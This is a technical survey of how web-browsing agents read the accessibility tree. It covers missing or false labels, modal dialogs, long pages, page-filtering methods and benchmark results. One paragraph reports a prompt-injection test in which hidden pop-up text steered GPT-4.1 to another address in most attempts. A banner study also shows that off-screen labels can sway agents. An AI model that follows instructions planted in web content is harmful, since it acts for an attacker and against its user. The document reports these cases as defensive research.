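When two agents attempt the same tasks, they can be compared more precisely by looking only at the tasks where their results differ. Gan and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 with and without written guides to the sites' procedures. After human review, the agent was counted as succeeding on 63 of 165 tasks with the guides and 57 without them. The guided agent succeeded on 20 tasks that the unguided agent failed, but failed 14 that the unguided agent completed. If the guides made no difference, each of those 34 tasks would be equally likely to favor either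 agent, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 14 would occur about 39% of the time.

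## What the accessibility tree leaves out or gets wrong

The accessibility tree can omit something that a sighted person would use, such as the meaning of an icon. It can also be false, as when a button has the wrong label. Even when every line is correct, the tree can mislead an agent by listing buttons that are behind a dialog and can't be used. Benchmark scores don't show how many failures began with these faults.

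### Missing information

Suppose the lamp shop has three icons at the top of each page: a heart for the wish list, a person for the account, and a cart. If the developers gave them no labels, the tree contains three buttons that differ only in their numbers:

```
[31] button ''
[32] button ''
[33] button ''
```

The model can guess that the cart comes last, as it does in many shops, or click each button and read the result. Trial and error does little harm here, but it is riskier when one of the icons is a bin that deletes something.

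Kwon and Lee give an example from a travel site where the links do have names:

```
[31] link 'go to'
[32] image
[33] StaticText 'Brazil'
[34] link 'go to'
```

The cards seem to repeat in the order link, picture, country, so "Brazil" probably belongs to link 31. Nothing in the text confirms this, because the tree's nesting follows how developers arranged the markup, not what the elements are for.

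Colour and position are missing too. Suppose a lamp is on sale:

```
StaticText '$52'
StaticText '$34'
button 'Add to Cart'
```

The accessibility tree can omit information that a page conveys only through styling or layout. Suppose a shop uses CSS to put a line through a lamp's old price of $52 and show its current price of $34 in red. The tree contains both prices but neither effect, so a model with a $40 limit has to guess that the lower price is current. Shops also use a border to mark the selected colour, or grey text for a size that has sold out. ARIA has states for both, but they appear in the tree only if developers add them. An instruction such as "buy the lamp at the top right" is also hard to follow from a tree without positions.

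Even good alternative text for a picture may omit a detail the task depends on. For example, "Arc desk lamp" leaves out whether the base is brass.

The largest gaps come from the `<canvas>` element, a blank rectangle in which a script paints pixels. The browser has no separate elements for the painted shapes, so a chart of twelve monthly sales figures may come out like this:

```
heading 'Sales by month'
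Canvas ''
```

Some diagram editors and spreadsheets also paint their controls on a canvas. Those controls have no element IDs, so an agent that can only click by ID can't use them. Developers can put ordinary HTML inside the canvas element, and the browser adds it to the tree without drawing it. But they then have to build and update a second version of the content.

Developers can also remove a visible element from the tree with the attribute `aria-hidden="true"`. This is usually sensible for a decorative icon beside a text label, but mistakenly adding it to a working button removes that button from the tree too.

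### False information

An `aria-label` takes precedence over a button's text, so a wrong label replaces the right words in the tree. This can happen when a developer copies the code for a "Close" button and changes only the visible text.

Zecchini (2026), in *How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix*, describes a test in which the web consultancy MERJ put misleading ARIA labels on two buttons. If the labels were swapped, the tree would have looked something like this:

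```
[12] button 'Cancel'    (the screen shows "Save")
[13] button 'Save'      (the screen shows "Cancel")
```

MERJ asked an agent to save a document, and the agent clicked Cancel first in all 25 runs, which chance can't explain. But MERJ tested several models, and this result is for one agent, so it doesn't show how often agents in general trust a false label. Zecchini also warns that a scenario that failed in December 2025 may pass with a newer model. MERJ has a commercial interest in such failures because it promotes a service for monitoring agents on its clients' sites.

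A missing role also gives a false impression, as with the clickable `<div>` on the lamp page:

```
[18] button 'Add to Cart'
[19] StaticText 'Save for later'
```

Google warns site owners about such fake buttons in web.dev's *Build agent-friendly websites*. The harm depends partly on the harness. WebArena gives text its own ID and clicks the middle of the text's rectangle, so `click [19]` would work if the model tried it. In a format that numbers only recognised controls, the model would have no ID for the button. If the fake button contained an icon instead of words, it would have no role, name or text, and WebArena's code would delete it from the observation.

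### Correct lines that mislead

Takeshita, Kawada and colleagues (2026), in *A11y-Compressor*, list several defects in the trees that agents receive from a desktop computer. Their paper appeared at the student workshop of ACL, a conference on computational linguistics. The trees are flat lists with one line per element. The first pair of numbers in each line is the position of the element's top left corner, and the second pair is its width and height. Here are some of the lines, with repeated text removed:

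```
push-button  No, thanks    (882, 649)   (214, 47)
push-button  Yes, I agree  (1107, 649)  (214, 47)
link         Read more     (659, 512)   (84, 19)
static       Read more     (667, 513)   (68, 17)
label        berry.png     (1556, 218)  (65, 17)
```

The first two buttons belong to a cookie dialog, but the list puts them at the same level as the page behind it. "Read more" appears twice, once as a link and once as the text inside the link. This duplicate is fairly harmless because both rectangles are centred at (701, 521.5), so a click on either one hits the link. The file name `berry.png` isn't visible on the screen.

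The listed coordinates give the corner of the "Yes, I agree" button, so an agent that clicks by position has to work out that the middle is at about (1214, 673). Takeshita and colleagues replace the corner and size with the centre, which removes this arithmetic and shortens the line.

Duplicates do more harm when one copy doesn't work. Many sites have one menu for wide screens and another for phones. If the styles move the phone menu past the left edge of the window instead of removing it with `display:none`, the tree contains both:

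```
[22] link 'Cart'
[23] link 'Sign in'
...
[410] link 'Cart'
[411] link 'Sign in'
```

Link 410 has the right role and name, but scrolling won't bring it into view. A click on it would fail silently in WebArena's original harness, while Playwright would return an error.

### The dialog in front of the flight form

Takeshita and colleagues ran an agent on a flight booking site where a privacy dialog blocked the form. They gave the same model, Qwen3-VL-32B, three versions of the screen.

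With the flattened tree, the agent did not detect that the dialog blocked the form. It tried to use elements behind the dialog and failed the task. With a screenshot, it detected the dialog but clicked in the wrong places until it ran out of steps. It succeeded with the third version, a shortened tree that listed the dialog's elements separately under the heading `MODAL`. It first tried to close the dialog, then determined that it had to set some switches, set them, and confirmed.

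A program uses fixed rules to build the shortened tree. It treats elements as part of a dialog if they contain words such as "cookie", or if they appeared since the last step while the rest of the screen stayed the same. It also removes duplicates and irrelevant elements, cuts long paragraphs, and sorts what remains into regions such as the main content.

Takeshita and colleagues then tested this program on 358 of OSWorld's desktop tasks. Only 44 of the tasks use only Chrome, and most of the rest involve office software, email, image editing or several applications at once. The agent had 15 steps and two attempts at each task, and a task counted as solved if either attempt succeeded.

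| What the model received | All 358 tasks | 44 Chrome tasks | Average input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| screenshot | 7.0% | 4.5% | not compared |
| flattened tree | 15.6% | 18.2% | 8,758 |
| lines that a smaller model selected from the tree | 15.1% | 13.6% | 3,096 |
| shortened tree with dialogs marked | 20.7% | 25.0% | 1,910 |

The reduction in tokens is large and clear, but the gain in success, about 18 tasks overall and three in Chrome, is less certain. Two separate samples of this size would differ by 18 tasks by chance about 8% of the time.

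Dialog detection was also less useful overall than the flight case suggests. When Takeshita and colleagues applied that part of the program alone, the agent completed 13.4% of the tasks, slightly fewer than with the untouched tree. Only the full combination did better. A stronger model might also infer from a line such as "Yes, I agree" that a dialog is open, even without a heading.

Site developers can prevent this fault by building the dialog with HTML's `<dialog>` element and opening it in modal mode. The browser then makes the rest of the page inert, and Chrome leaves the inert content out of the tree. Dialogs made from generic boxes don't trigger this behavior because nothing identifies them to the browser as modal.

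### How common the faults are

WebAIM, an accessibility organisation at Utah State University, scans the home pages of a million popular websites every year with an automated checker. WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* (2026) reports an average of 56.1 detected errors per page in 2026, up from 51 a year earlier. The share of home pages with at least one detected failure rose from 94.8% to 95.9%, according to Ott's *This Still Not for Everyone*.

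Those totals overstate the problem for agents that read the tree. In the previous year's survey, 29.6 of the 51 errors per page were low-contrast text, which doesn't affect the tree (WebAIM, 2025). The following errors do affect it. The 2026 figures come from *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* (2026), by the web development company Agiledrop.

| Error | Home pages, 2025 | Home pages, 2026 | What the agent may receive |
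|---|---|---|---|
| image without alternative text | 55.5% | 53.1% | no line, or an image with no name |
| form field without a label | 48.2% | 51.0% | `textbox ''` |
| empty link | 45.4% | 46.3% | `link ''` |
| empty button | 29.6% | 30.6% | `button ''` |

About three in ten home pages therefore have at least one button like the lamp shop's icons. The 2025 survey also found that 34.2% of form fields, or about two per page, had no proper label. It found that 18.5% of images had no alternative text, and 44% of those were links, which comes to nearly five poorly described links per page. Of the images that did have alternative text, 13.4% had something questionable, such as "image" or a file name, so the useless "Image" label in WebArena's shop is realistic.

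Shopping sites had more errors per page than any other category in 2025, averaging 71.2. Sites built with Magento, the software behind WebArena's shop, averaged 85.4. Shopping is one of the most commonly proposed uses for browsing agents, so agents may encounter more errors per page than the overall average.

The survey covers only home pages, and a checkout form may be better or worse. It also can't measure false labels well, because an automated checker can detect that a button has no name but would probably pass a "Save" button labelled "Cancel". WebAIM reports that 35% of ARIA menus lacked markup or behaviour that such menus need. Pages with ARIA averaged 57 errors, compared with 27 for pages without it. ARIA didn't necessarily cause the extra errors, since pages that use it tend to be more complex.

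### How much the faults lower success

The most direct test is to give an agent the same task before and after someone repairs the page. AudioEye, which sells accessibility software and services, did this in September 2026 with 1,560 attempts on six websites. On the site with the most accessibility issues, task completion rose from 31% to 96% after the repairs, according to *AI agents promise digital independence, but what does the research actually show?* (A11y explained, 2026).

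That is a very large effect, but it comes from the worst of the six sites, and AudioEye sells the repairs. AudioEye's headline figure of "up to 68 percent" appears to be the same result expressed as a relative drop, since 31% is 68% below 96%. A site with a few unlabelled icons would presumably gain much less.

In *Machine-Readable Ads*, Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025) ran a controlled experiment on a copy of a news site, varying how it presented advertising banners. Agents clicked a banner only when it had a proper button or a text label positioned off the screen, where screen readers can speak it but people looking at the page can't see it. This supports the idea that agents depend on markup, even when the banner is plainly visible. It also shows that a site can influence an agent with words that its user never sees. Clicking an advert isn't usually the task, though, so the result doesn't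 translate into a success rate for shopping or filling in forms. Mühle works for a data and marketing company.

In *A11y-CUA Dataset*, Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a group of people the same 60 everyday tasks on a Windows computer, 12 of them on the web.

| Who did the tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|
| sighted people | 99.1% |
| blind and low-vision people with assistive technology | 84.6% |
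| Claude with mouse and keyboard | 78.3% |
| Claude with the keyboard only | 41.7% |
| Claude with a magnified view | 28.3% |

The drop from 78.3% to 41.7% measures how badly Claude coped without a mouse, not the cost of poor accessibility. Claude worked from screenshots in all three conditions, and Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues changed only its controls or its view, not the applications or their markup. Without a mouse, Claude often kept sending keystrokes to the wrong window after a dialog opened. The magnifier score of 28.3% is also doubtful, because it would mean 17 successes and the paper's breakdown by category mentions only two.

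The human results are more relevant to the tree because screen readers depend on the same roles, names and states that browsing agents receive. The blind and low-vision participants used no mouse and still completed most of the tasks, so that information was often enough for someone who knew how to explore with it. However, the tasks mostly used mainstream software such as Word, Excel and Chrome, which may have better markup than an ordinary shop's website.

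Zecchini concludes from MERJ's tests that a "large and commercially important" group of agent failures comes from faults that accessibility work already addresses. The AudioEye result and the banner experiment are consistent with this conclusion. But none of this evidence shows what share of all failures better markup would prevent on ordinary websites.

### Repairs in the harness

A harness can fill in some missing names from the DOM. Kwon and Lee's method adds a link's address or an image's file path, which is useful when the address is `/wishlist` but not when it is `/p/8841` or the file is `img_0032.jpg`. The method also doesn't work for most buttons, because they usually have no address. A harness could print a button's class name, such as `icon-trash`, but many build tools replace these names with random letters.

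These additions would not reveal a false label, because the harness adds them only when the name is empty. The harness could compare each `aria-label` with the text inside the element and print both when they differ, but many differences are legitimate. For example, a button that shows only "Buy" may have the label "Buy Arc desk lamp", which is more useful than the visible text.

Playwright marks elements that show a hand cursor, which can help identify clickable elements whose roles are missing. But elements inherit the cursor from the box that contains them, so a clickable product card can show a hand over its title, price and picture, and the harness must work out which element to mark. The cursor also doesn't show what a click will do. Looking for elements with click scripts is no more reliable, because React, a popular tool for building websites, attaches its scripts to a container around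 the whole application rather than to each button.

A screenshot can supply most of what the tree lacks, including colours, pictures, charts on a canvas, and which dialog is in front. It would also have shown MERJ's agent the word "Save" on the right button. According to web.dev, modern agents combine the tree with an image of the page for this reason. Search Engine Journal's *The Accessibility Tree Is How AI Agents Read Your Site. Its Breaking* lists canvas applications and dense layouts as cases where agents add vision.

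The two sources complement each other in the flight example, where the screenshot showed the dialog and the tree gave the exact position of its buttons. But a screenshot doesn't show where a link leads or what an unfamiliar icon does. When the screenshot and the tree disagree, as they would with MERJ's buttons, the model still has to choose which to rely on. Whether screenshots raise success rates overall depends heavily on the model.

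### Repairs on the site

Site owners can fix these faults in their pages, and the companies that build agents now ask them to. *Accessibility for agents*, from Google's Chrome for Developers, warns that missing labels can stop an agent from completing a task, and recommends an automated audit called Lighthouse. Search Engine Journal suggests printing the page's tree and checking by hand that every important action has the right role and a clear name. A manual check can reveal a false label, which an automated audit cannot, because a person can compare a button's name with what the button does.

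OpenAI told site owners to add descriptive ARIA roles, labels and states so that its browser, ChatGPT Atlas, could use their pages more accurately. The accessibility specialist Adrian Roselli objects to this advice in *OpenAI, ARIA, and SEO: Making the Web Worse* (2025). Browsers already give a native button with visible text the correct role and name, so an added `aria-label` can only repeat the name or replace it. Site owners who write labels to attract agents, as others stuff pages with search terms, could make the tree worse for both agents and people who depend on screen readers.

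Success with an agent doesn't show that a page works for those people, either. Alsacréations' *Un clic réussi ne prouve pas l’accessibilité au clavier* uses an experiment in Playwright MCP to show that a successful automated click doesn't prove that someone can operate the control from a keyboard. The fake button that Murg repaired with `role="button"`, for example, ignored the Enter key until she wrote a script for it.

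## Pages too long to read and content below the screen

An agent can also miss a well-labelled button because the button is too far down the page. If the harness prints only the viewport, the model gets no lines for elements below it and no sign that scrolling would help. If the harness prints the whole tree, the button's line is one of hundreds or thousands, all of which use tokens at every step. Gaur and Lane (2026) write in *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents* that a page's tree often has 20,000 to 80,000 tokens. WebArena's pages are shorter, at about 6,400 tokens per step for a plain agent in BrowserGym.

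### The window or the whole page

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AGENTOCCAM*, compared showing an agent only the viewport with showing it the whole page, using GPT-4 Turbo on all 812 WebArena tasks. The agent that read the viewport and could scroll completed 25.9% of the tasks, with 1,652 tokens per observation. When they removed the scroll command and printed the whole page, the observation rose to 3,376 tokens and the success rate to 31.7%. They had noticed that agents scrolled aimlessly when an essential link wasn't near the top.

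The gain depended on the site. The success rate rose from 33.0% to 52.8% on the forum, where threads are long, and from 24.4% to 35.0% on GitLab. About two fewer tasks succeeded on the map, where pages are short.

Cutting the page off at a fixed length clearly lowers an agent's success rate. In *FocusAgent*, Kerboua, Omidi Shayegan and colleagues (2025) gave a GPT-4.1 agent up to 40,000 tokens of context, then only 5,000, dropping the bottom of any page that didn't fit. Success fell from 53.6% to 44.5% on WorkArena and from 36.5% to 29.1% on 381 WebArena tasks.

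Both experiments favour printing more of the page, at least when it fits comfortably in the context window. Enomoto and colleagues found that some stronger models do better with the much longer HTML.

### Content that isn't in the tree yet

The whole tree covers only what the browser holds at that moment. Websites have several ways of keeping the rest back:

| Technique | What the tree contains | Sign that there is more | How to get the rest |
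|---|---|---|---|
| pagination | one page of results | a "Next" link, often a total | follow the link |
| collapsed section | the button that opens it | `expanded: False`, if the markup is right | click the button |
| lazy loading | the parts near the window | an empty placeholder or nothing | scroll down |
| infinite scroll | the batches loaded so far | often nothing | scroll to the end, repeatedly |
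| virtualised list | the rows near the window | sometimes a total | scroll through the list |

Pagination is easiest for an agent because there is a visible link to the next page. With infinite scroll, a page showing the first 20 lamps can look complete. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that many shops load more products only when the user scrolls down. An agent without a scroll command would see only the first batch, so removing the command, which helped on WebArena, could make the agent perform worse on a real shop. Infinite scroll also makes the tree grow with each batch, which pushes the footer further down.

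A virtualised list keeps only the rows near the window in the DOM, and its script deletes or reuses the others as the user scrolls. Long lists draw quickly this way, but the DOM never contains the full list, so no harness that reads the page can print it.

### The cheapest of 200 lamps

Suppose a lamp supplier has a table of 200 lamps in no particular order, and only 20 rows exist at a time. The first observation might include:

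```
[301] row 'Arc desk lamp $34'
[304] row 'Clip-on lamp $52'
...
[358] row 'Reading lamp $41'
```

If the $34 arc lamp is the cheapest in these 20 rows, a model that answers without reading the rest will return it. The chance that the cheapest lamp overall is among the first 20 is 10%.

The agent has to scroll to check every row. If each scroll moves the table by 15 rows, the agent reaches the end in 12 scrolls. Consecutive observations share five rows, so the model can confirm that it hasn't skipped any. If each scroll moved the table by 25 rows, rows 21 to 25 would never appear in an observation.

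The agent also has to remember what it has read. Suppose the cheapest lamp costs $19 and is in row 47, which appears after the second scroll. A few scrolls later, that row is gone from the tree. WebArena's first agent was given no history except its previous action, so it would have lost the price too. AgentOccam, built by Yang and colleagues, has a `note` command for recording such details. To open the lamp's page, the agent must scroll back up nine times, because row 47 has no element ID until it is back in the tree. The total is 21 scrolls, which is within WebArena's limit of 30 steps but over the 15 that many WorkArena tests allow.

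Scrolling may not work if the table has its own scroll bar, because WebArena's `scroll` command moves only the whole page. The agent may also be unable to tell that the table has 200 rows. Developers can state the total with the ARIA attribute `aria-rowcount`, but Chrome's DevTools Protocol doesn't list row counts among the properties it returns, so the harness would have to read the attribute from the DOM.

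A person would probably sort the table by price and read the top row. One click is enough if the site sorts all 200 lamps, not just the loaded ones. But agents have been bad at sorting. In tests by Kerboua and colleagues, GPT-4.1 with the full tree completed 15% of WorkArena's sorting tasks and 6% of its filtering tasks.

### AgentOccam's shorter pages and shorter list of commands

AgentOccam shortens the page with fixed rules, so it needs no second model. It changes the observation in three ways:

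1. It merges a text line with a link or button that has the same words. `StaticText [761] 'My Account'` and `link [1312] 'My Account'` become one line.
2. It turns tables and lists into Markdown, a light text format. A row of the store's best-seller table becomes `| Sprite Stasis Ball 65 cm | 27.00 | 6 |`, without a separate line and role for each cell.
3. It shortens the record of earlier pages. At each step, the model lists the IDs of the elements that matter, which Yang and colleagues call pivotal nodes. The harness saves those elements with their ancestors, siblings and descendants, and drops the rest. From Google's home page, for example, it keeps the search box and nearby buttons but not the links to Gmail and the privacy policy.

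They also removed commands that the model rarely used or often misused, including `hover`, `press`, `goto` and the tab commands. Two new commands let the model edit a plan. `branch` adds a subgoal, and `prune` abandons one and returns to an earlier point in the plan. When the model starts a new subgoal, the harness drops the steps taken for earlier subgoals from the prompt.

Yang and colleagues added these changes one at a time, using a version of WebArena with corrected checks:

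| Version, each including the changes above it | Success rate | Tokens per observation | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena's original agent | 16.5% | 2,210 | 6.2 |
| fewer commands | 25.9% | 1,652 | 13.3 |
| whole page, no scrolling | 31.7% | 3,376 | 12.7 |
| merged lines and Markdown | 37.1% | 2,891 | 12.0 |
| pivotal nodes in the record | 38.2% | 3,051 | 8.6 |
| planning commands | 43.1% | 2,931 | 9.0 |

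Shortening the list of commands produced the biggest gain. The final agent read longer observations than the original, so its success doesn't show that less text is always better. Merging and Markdown reduced the text by 14% and raised the overall score, but the success rate on GitLab fell from 35.0% to 26.7%.

The gain from planning, about 40 tasks, is harder to explain because the model used `branch` and `prune` only 81 times in total. Its use of `go_back` rose from 94 to 339, so the planning instructions may have made it more likely to leave a bad page. Some of the gain may also be due to chance.

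### Filters that use a model

Fixed rules can remove repetition, but they can't tell which parts of a page matter for a particular task. FocusAgent gives that job to a smaller, cheaper model:

1. The harness numbers every line of the tree.
2. The smaller model reads the instruction and the numbered tree, reasons briefly, and returns the ranges of lines to keep.
3. The harness deletes the other lines and leaves a marker such as "pruned 181 lines" in each gap.
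4. The main model reads the shortened tree and chooses an action.

The smaller model has to read the whole page, so the filter saves money only if it removes enough. Let $C_S$ and $C_L$ be the prices per token of the small and large models, and $\alpha$ the share of the page that the filter keeps. Counting only the tokens of the page, the filter pays for itself if:

$$C_S + \alpha C_L \le C_L, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \alpha \le 1 - \frac{C_S}{C_L}$$

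At the prices Kerboua and colleagues used, $0.40 and $2 per million tokens, the filter has to remove at least 20% of the page. It removed between 50% and 63% in these tests:

| Main model | Filter model | WorkArena, full tree | WorkArena, filtered | WebArena, full tree | WebArena, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 mini | 53.6% | 53.2% | 36.5% | 39.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | 53.6% | 51.5% | 36.5% | 32.3% |
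| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 mini | 56.7% | 52.7% | 44.6% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | GPT-5 mini | 27.0% | 38.2% | 22.0% | 21.8% |

Each score has a standard error of two to three points, so most of the differences could be due to chance. The clear exception is Qwen's gain of 11 points on WorkArena. For GPT-4.1, the better filter model cut the cost of the WorkArena run from $55.60 to $38.10 with almost no drop in score. But with GPT-4.1 mini as the filter, the average time the models took per step rose from 2.5 to 10.1 seconds.

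The filter's instructions also affect the agent's success rate. On 114 forum tasks, the agent succeeded on 52.6% with instructions to keep a line if in doubt, 47.8% with instructions to discard lines freely, and 39.5% with no advice about doubtful lines.

*Prune4Web* (2025) uses a program to filter the page so that no model has to read all of it. A planning model looks at a screenshot and writes the next small goal, such as "set the maximum price". A second model turns this goal into a scoring program, essentially a set of weighted keywords. The program scores each DOM element by matching these keywords against its text and attributes, then keeps the highest-scoring elements. The acting model chooses from this short list.

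In a test that supplied the correct small goal at each step, pruning raised the rate of choosing the right element from 46.8% to over 80%. However, as Kerboua and colleagues point out, the developers tested the method only on recorded pages. A live agent also has to write its own goals and recover when one is wrong.

*Learning to Contextualize Web Pages for Enhanced Decision Making by LLM Agents* (2025) presents LCoW, which trains a model to rewrite pages for the agent. The model extracts the relevant elements and explains what they do. For example, it might add that clicking a column header sorts the table by price. The training favours rewrites that lead the agent's own model to the right action, so LCoW can improve an agent even when only the company that owns the agent's model can retrain it. LCoW reduced invalid and repeated actions, which the paper describes as the main way web agents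 fail. The extra risk of rewriting is that the rewriting model can describe a button wrongly, as well as leave it out.

*Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) measured how long such filters take. The researchers adapted FocusAgent to HTML, then ran it and Prune4Web on WorkArena with open models on their own servers. A step took 65.7 seconds with the full HTML, 79.7 with Prune4Web and 210.5 with FocusAgent. The filters' own reading and writing took more time than the shorter observations saved. The times would differ with hosted models, but a short observation doesn't guarantee a fast agent.

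### When the filter removes the wrong line

A model can't click an element if the filter has deleted its ID. On a WorkArena task to order an iPad mini, FocusAgent's filter kept the product listing but left out the "Preview" button that opens the colour and storage options. The main model scrolled up and down looking for the options until it ran out of steps. With the full tree, the same model completed the task.

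Kerboua and colleagues found 15 WorkArena attempts in which GPT-4.1 succeeded with the full tree and failed with the filter, and 18 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Four of Claude's attempts required reading the highest and lowest values in a chart. These values were in image descriptions or ARIA labels, which the filter removed. Claude answered in one step with the full tree, but with the filter it spent all 15 steps browsing other pages.

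Losing very little text can make an agent fail. Enomoto and colleagues took steps from successful attempts, removed the items that the model had reported using, and reran the task from there. If the task failed twice, they searched for the smallest removal that still caused the failure. In 80% of the 59 cases they found on WorkArena, that removal was a single item, such as one element's text or one attribute.

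Filters that match words are especially likely to remove content the agent needs. In one case, an agent creating a user account needed the date format `dd/MM/yyyy`, which shares no word with the instruction. A keyword search missed it even when it kept the 500 best matches, but a simple program that kept every drop-down list and its options included it.

Sometimes there is a good reason to filter out an element that the agent needs. Kerboua and colleagues tested FocusAgent against prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions for the agent into a web page. In 114 forum tasks, a pop-up contained hidden text telling the agent to visit another address. GPT-4.1 followed that instruction in 90.4% of attempts with the full tree, and in 1.0% with the filter and a warning about attacks. But with the filter and warning it completed only 2.0% of the tasks, because the filter had removed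 the whole pop-up from the tree, including the close button. The pop-up stayed open on the page and blocked every click behind it. Keeping the close button would have been unsafe because its label contained the attack.

One compromise is to delete the text of irrelevant lines but keep their IDs and roles. The model can still click `[a371] button` but has to guess what the button does. With this version, GPT-4.1 scored 53.9% on WorkArena, about the same as with the full tree. The filter removed only 22% of the text, barely enough to offset the cost of running it.

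### Region4Web: dividing the page by purpose

Kwon and Lee's Region4Web works with groups of elements instead of single lines. Their analysis of Mind2Web, which records people using real websites, suggests why this might help. The pages had 2,473 DOM nodes on average, but a person typically took about six actions on a page during a task. In 81.7% of pairs of consecutive actions on the same page, the two elements used were more closely nested than a typical random pair. For example, after filling in one field of a form, people usually go on to another field or the submit button.

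The first stage divides the accessibility tree into regions by cutting some parent-child links. On the lamp shop's results page, it should cut the link between the list and each lamp's card, but keep the links between a card and its title, price and button. A fixed rule can't do this reliably because the same structure can serve different purposes. Kwon and Lee compare a grid of products, in which each card is its own region, with a grid of travel destinations that forms a single showcase.

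A small neural network makes the cuts, working from the bottom of the tree to the top. For a parent $v$ and its child $c$, it computes a score:

$$\hat{y}_{v,c} = \text{EdgeClassifier}(x_v,\; r_c,\; \bar{r})$$

$x_v$ describes the parent by its role, depth, number of children and a few similar features. $r_c$ summarises the part of the tree already merged into the child, and $\bar{r}$ is the average of these summaries over all the parent's children. If the score is at least 0.55, the link is cut and the child's part becomes a region. Otherwise the child joins its parent's region. The network then summarises the parent from its own features and the children that joined it, and moves up the tree. The network uses whether an element has a name, but never the words in the name.

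In the second stage, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters reads each region and writes its purpose and a summary of its current state. For part of the store's back office, it wrote the purpose "Average order value display" and summarized the state as an average of $0.00 with no controls. The number of regions ranges from 13 for a page of driving directions to 345 for a long forum thread.

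GPT-5 mini produced the training examples by dividing 21,974 pages from 253 websites into regions. It then checked its own output, and Kwon and Lee kept only the 2,052 pages on which it found no mistakes. They attribute most of the rejections to the untidiness of real websites, so the network learned mainly from tidy pages. On pages held back from training, about 77% of the network's regions overlapped well with GPT-5 mini's.

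### PageDigest: choosing regions and tracking changes

PageDigest uses these regions to build a shorter observation. When the agent arrives on a new page, its own model reads the purposes and summaries, together with the instruction and earlier actions, and selects the relevant regions. The harness prints those in full, with element IDs, and gives only the purposes of the others. On the lamp page, the observation might look like this:

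```
Region: product details and purchase
    heading 'Arc desk lamp'
    StaticText '$34'
    [1582] button 'Add to Cart'
Region: customer reviews
Region: site navigation menu
```

The agent can't click anything in the last two regions, but the model's input still shows that they exist. If the agent needs one of them, it can use an extra command, `view_all`, which prints every region in full until the agent leaves the page. With GPT-5.1, the agent used this fallback in 38.1% of tasks. The fallback helps only if the model infers that something may be missing, which is easier from the list of purposes than from a bare count of deleted lines.

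While the agent stays on the page, the harness compares each new tree with the one captured when the agent arrived. It deletes removed elements, updates changed values, and lists new elements in a separate group. These changes are usually small. In Mind2Web, 74.4% of steps within a page changed less than 5% of the elements, including the 52.9% that changed none.

The method detects a new page by its address, so it could work poorly on sites that replace most of the page without changing the address. It would keep the old selection and put nearly everything on the screen in the group of new elements. The supplier's table would have a milder version of this problem, since its new rows would appear outside the table's region after each scroll.

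Gaur and Lane go further and propose not rereading an unchanged page at all. In their design, a separate model reads the page and returns a short summary. It rereads the page only after the address changes, an action fails, a control such as a menu or dialog appears, or the page changes in a way the agent didn't cause. They present this as a sketch and haven't tested it. The design could also fail on the supplier's table, because new rows after a scroll don't clearly match any of the four triggers.

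### Results by site

Kwon and Lee tested PageDigest on WebArena with four models. The average observation fell from 6,437 to 3,671 tokens, or 43%, and the success rate rose by an average of 2.3 percentage points. The table gives the change in points on each site:

| Model | Shop | Store management | Forum | GitLab | Map | Overall | Tokens per observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | +2.1 | −2.6 | −4.6 | +4.4 | +3.6 | +2.3 | 6,116 to 4,302 |
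| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +1.6 | +3.3 | +5.3 | −2.1 | +5.5 | +2.2 | 6,705 to 3,207 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +2.6 | +2.6 | +2.6 | +6.1 | 0.0 | +3.0 | 7,158 to 4,521 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +15.7 | −7.6 | +1.6 | −0.1 | −4.0 | +1.7 | 5,767 to 2,654 |

The reduction in observation length is well supported, but the gain in success is less certain. The gain of 2.3 points is about 19 tasks, and a difference of that size between two single runs could easily be chance. All four models improved overall, which makes a small real gain more likely. The shop was the only site where every model improved. Qwen gained about 29 tasks there and lost about half as many across the other sites. When Kwon and Lee added PageDigest to two older agents built on GPT-4o, success fell by 0.8 points for SteP and rose by 0.7 points for AgentOccam.

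GPT-5.1 completed 48.5% of the 165 tasks in WebArena-Lite with the ordinary tree and 53.9% with PageDigest, a difference of nine tasks. In another version, the harness tracked changes in the same way, but the model extracted and explained single elements, like LCoW without the special training. That version completed 46.1%, with observations almost as short as PageDigest's. PageDigest completed about 13 more tasks than that version, which suggests that the regions help, although the sample is small.

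Choosing regions uses up part of the savings. Over a whole task, the median number of observation tokens fell by 25%, from 26,707 to 19,944, counting the text for choosing regions and any use of `view_all`.

Kwon and Lee also examined 50 failed attempts, ten from each site. One had a badly divided region, one had a bad description, and in five the model hadn't selected a region it needed. None had errors in tracking changes. The main model chose a wrong action in 45 attempts, and the test environment had a fault in eight. The categories overlap because an attempt can have several causes. The sample is small and comes from WebArena, whose accessibility trees are unusually consistent. Kwon and Lee acknowledge that the network that divides the page would have less information to use on sites with poor markup.

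## The tree compared with HTML and screenshots

Researchers have built filters that give the model less of the accessibility tree to read. In April 2026, Enomoto and colleagues instead gave models more to read by replacing the tree with the page's HTML. This helped most of the stronger models but hurt most of the weaker ones.

The test used 330 WorkArena tasks, with a limit of 15 steps. All the agents chose elements by ID and acted through Playwright, so switching to HTML changed the model's input but not how actions were carried out. The HTML also included layout information from the page's styles.

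### Results by model

| Model and setting | Tree | HTML | Tree and screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high effort | 55.8% | 73.3% | 59.7% |
| GPT-5.1, low effort | 49.1% | 57.9% | 55.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 67.0% | 53.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, up to 16,384 thinking tokens | 45.5% | 56.7% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, up to 128 thinking tokens | 28.5% | 34.5% | 32.7% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 39.7% | 32.1% | can't read images |
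| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 46.7% | 38.8% | can't read images |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 46.4% | 27.6% | can't read images |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 45.0% | 39.8% | 44.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.2% | 3.6% | can't read images |
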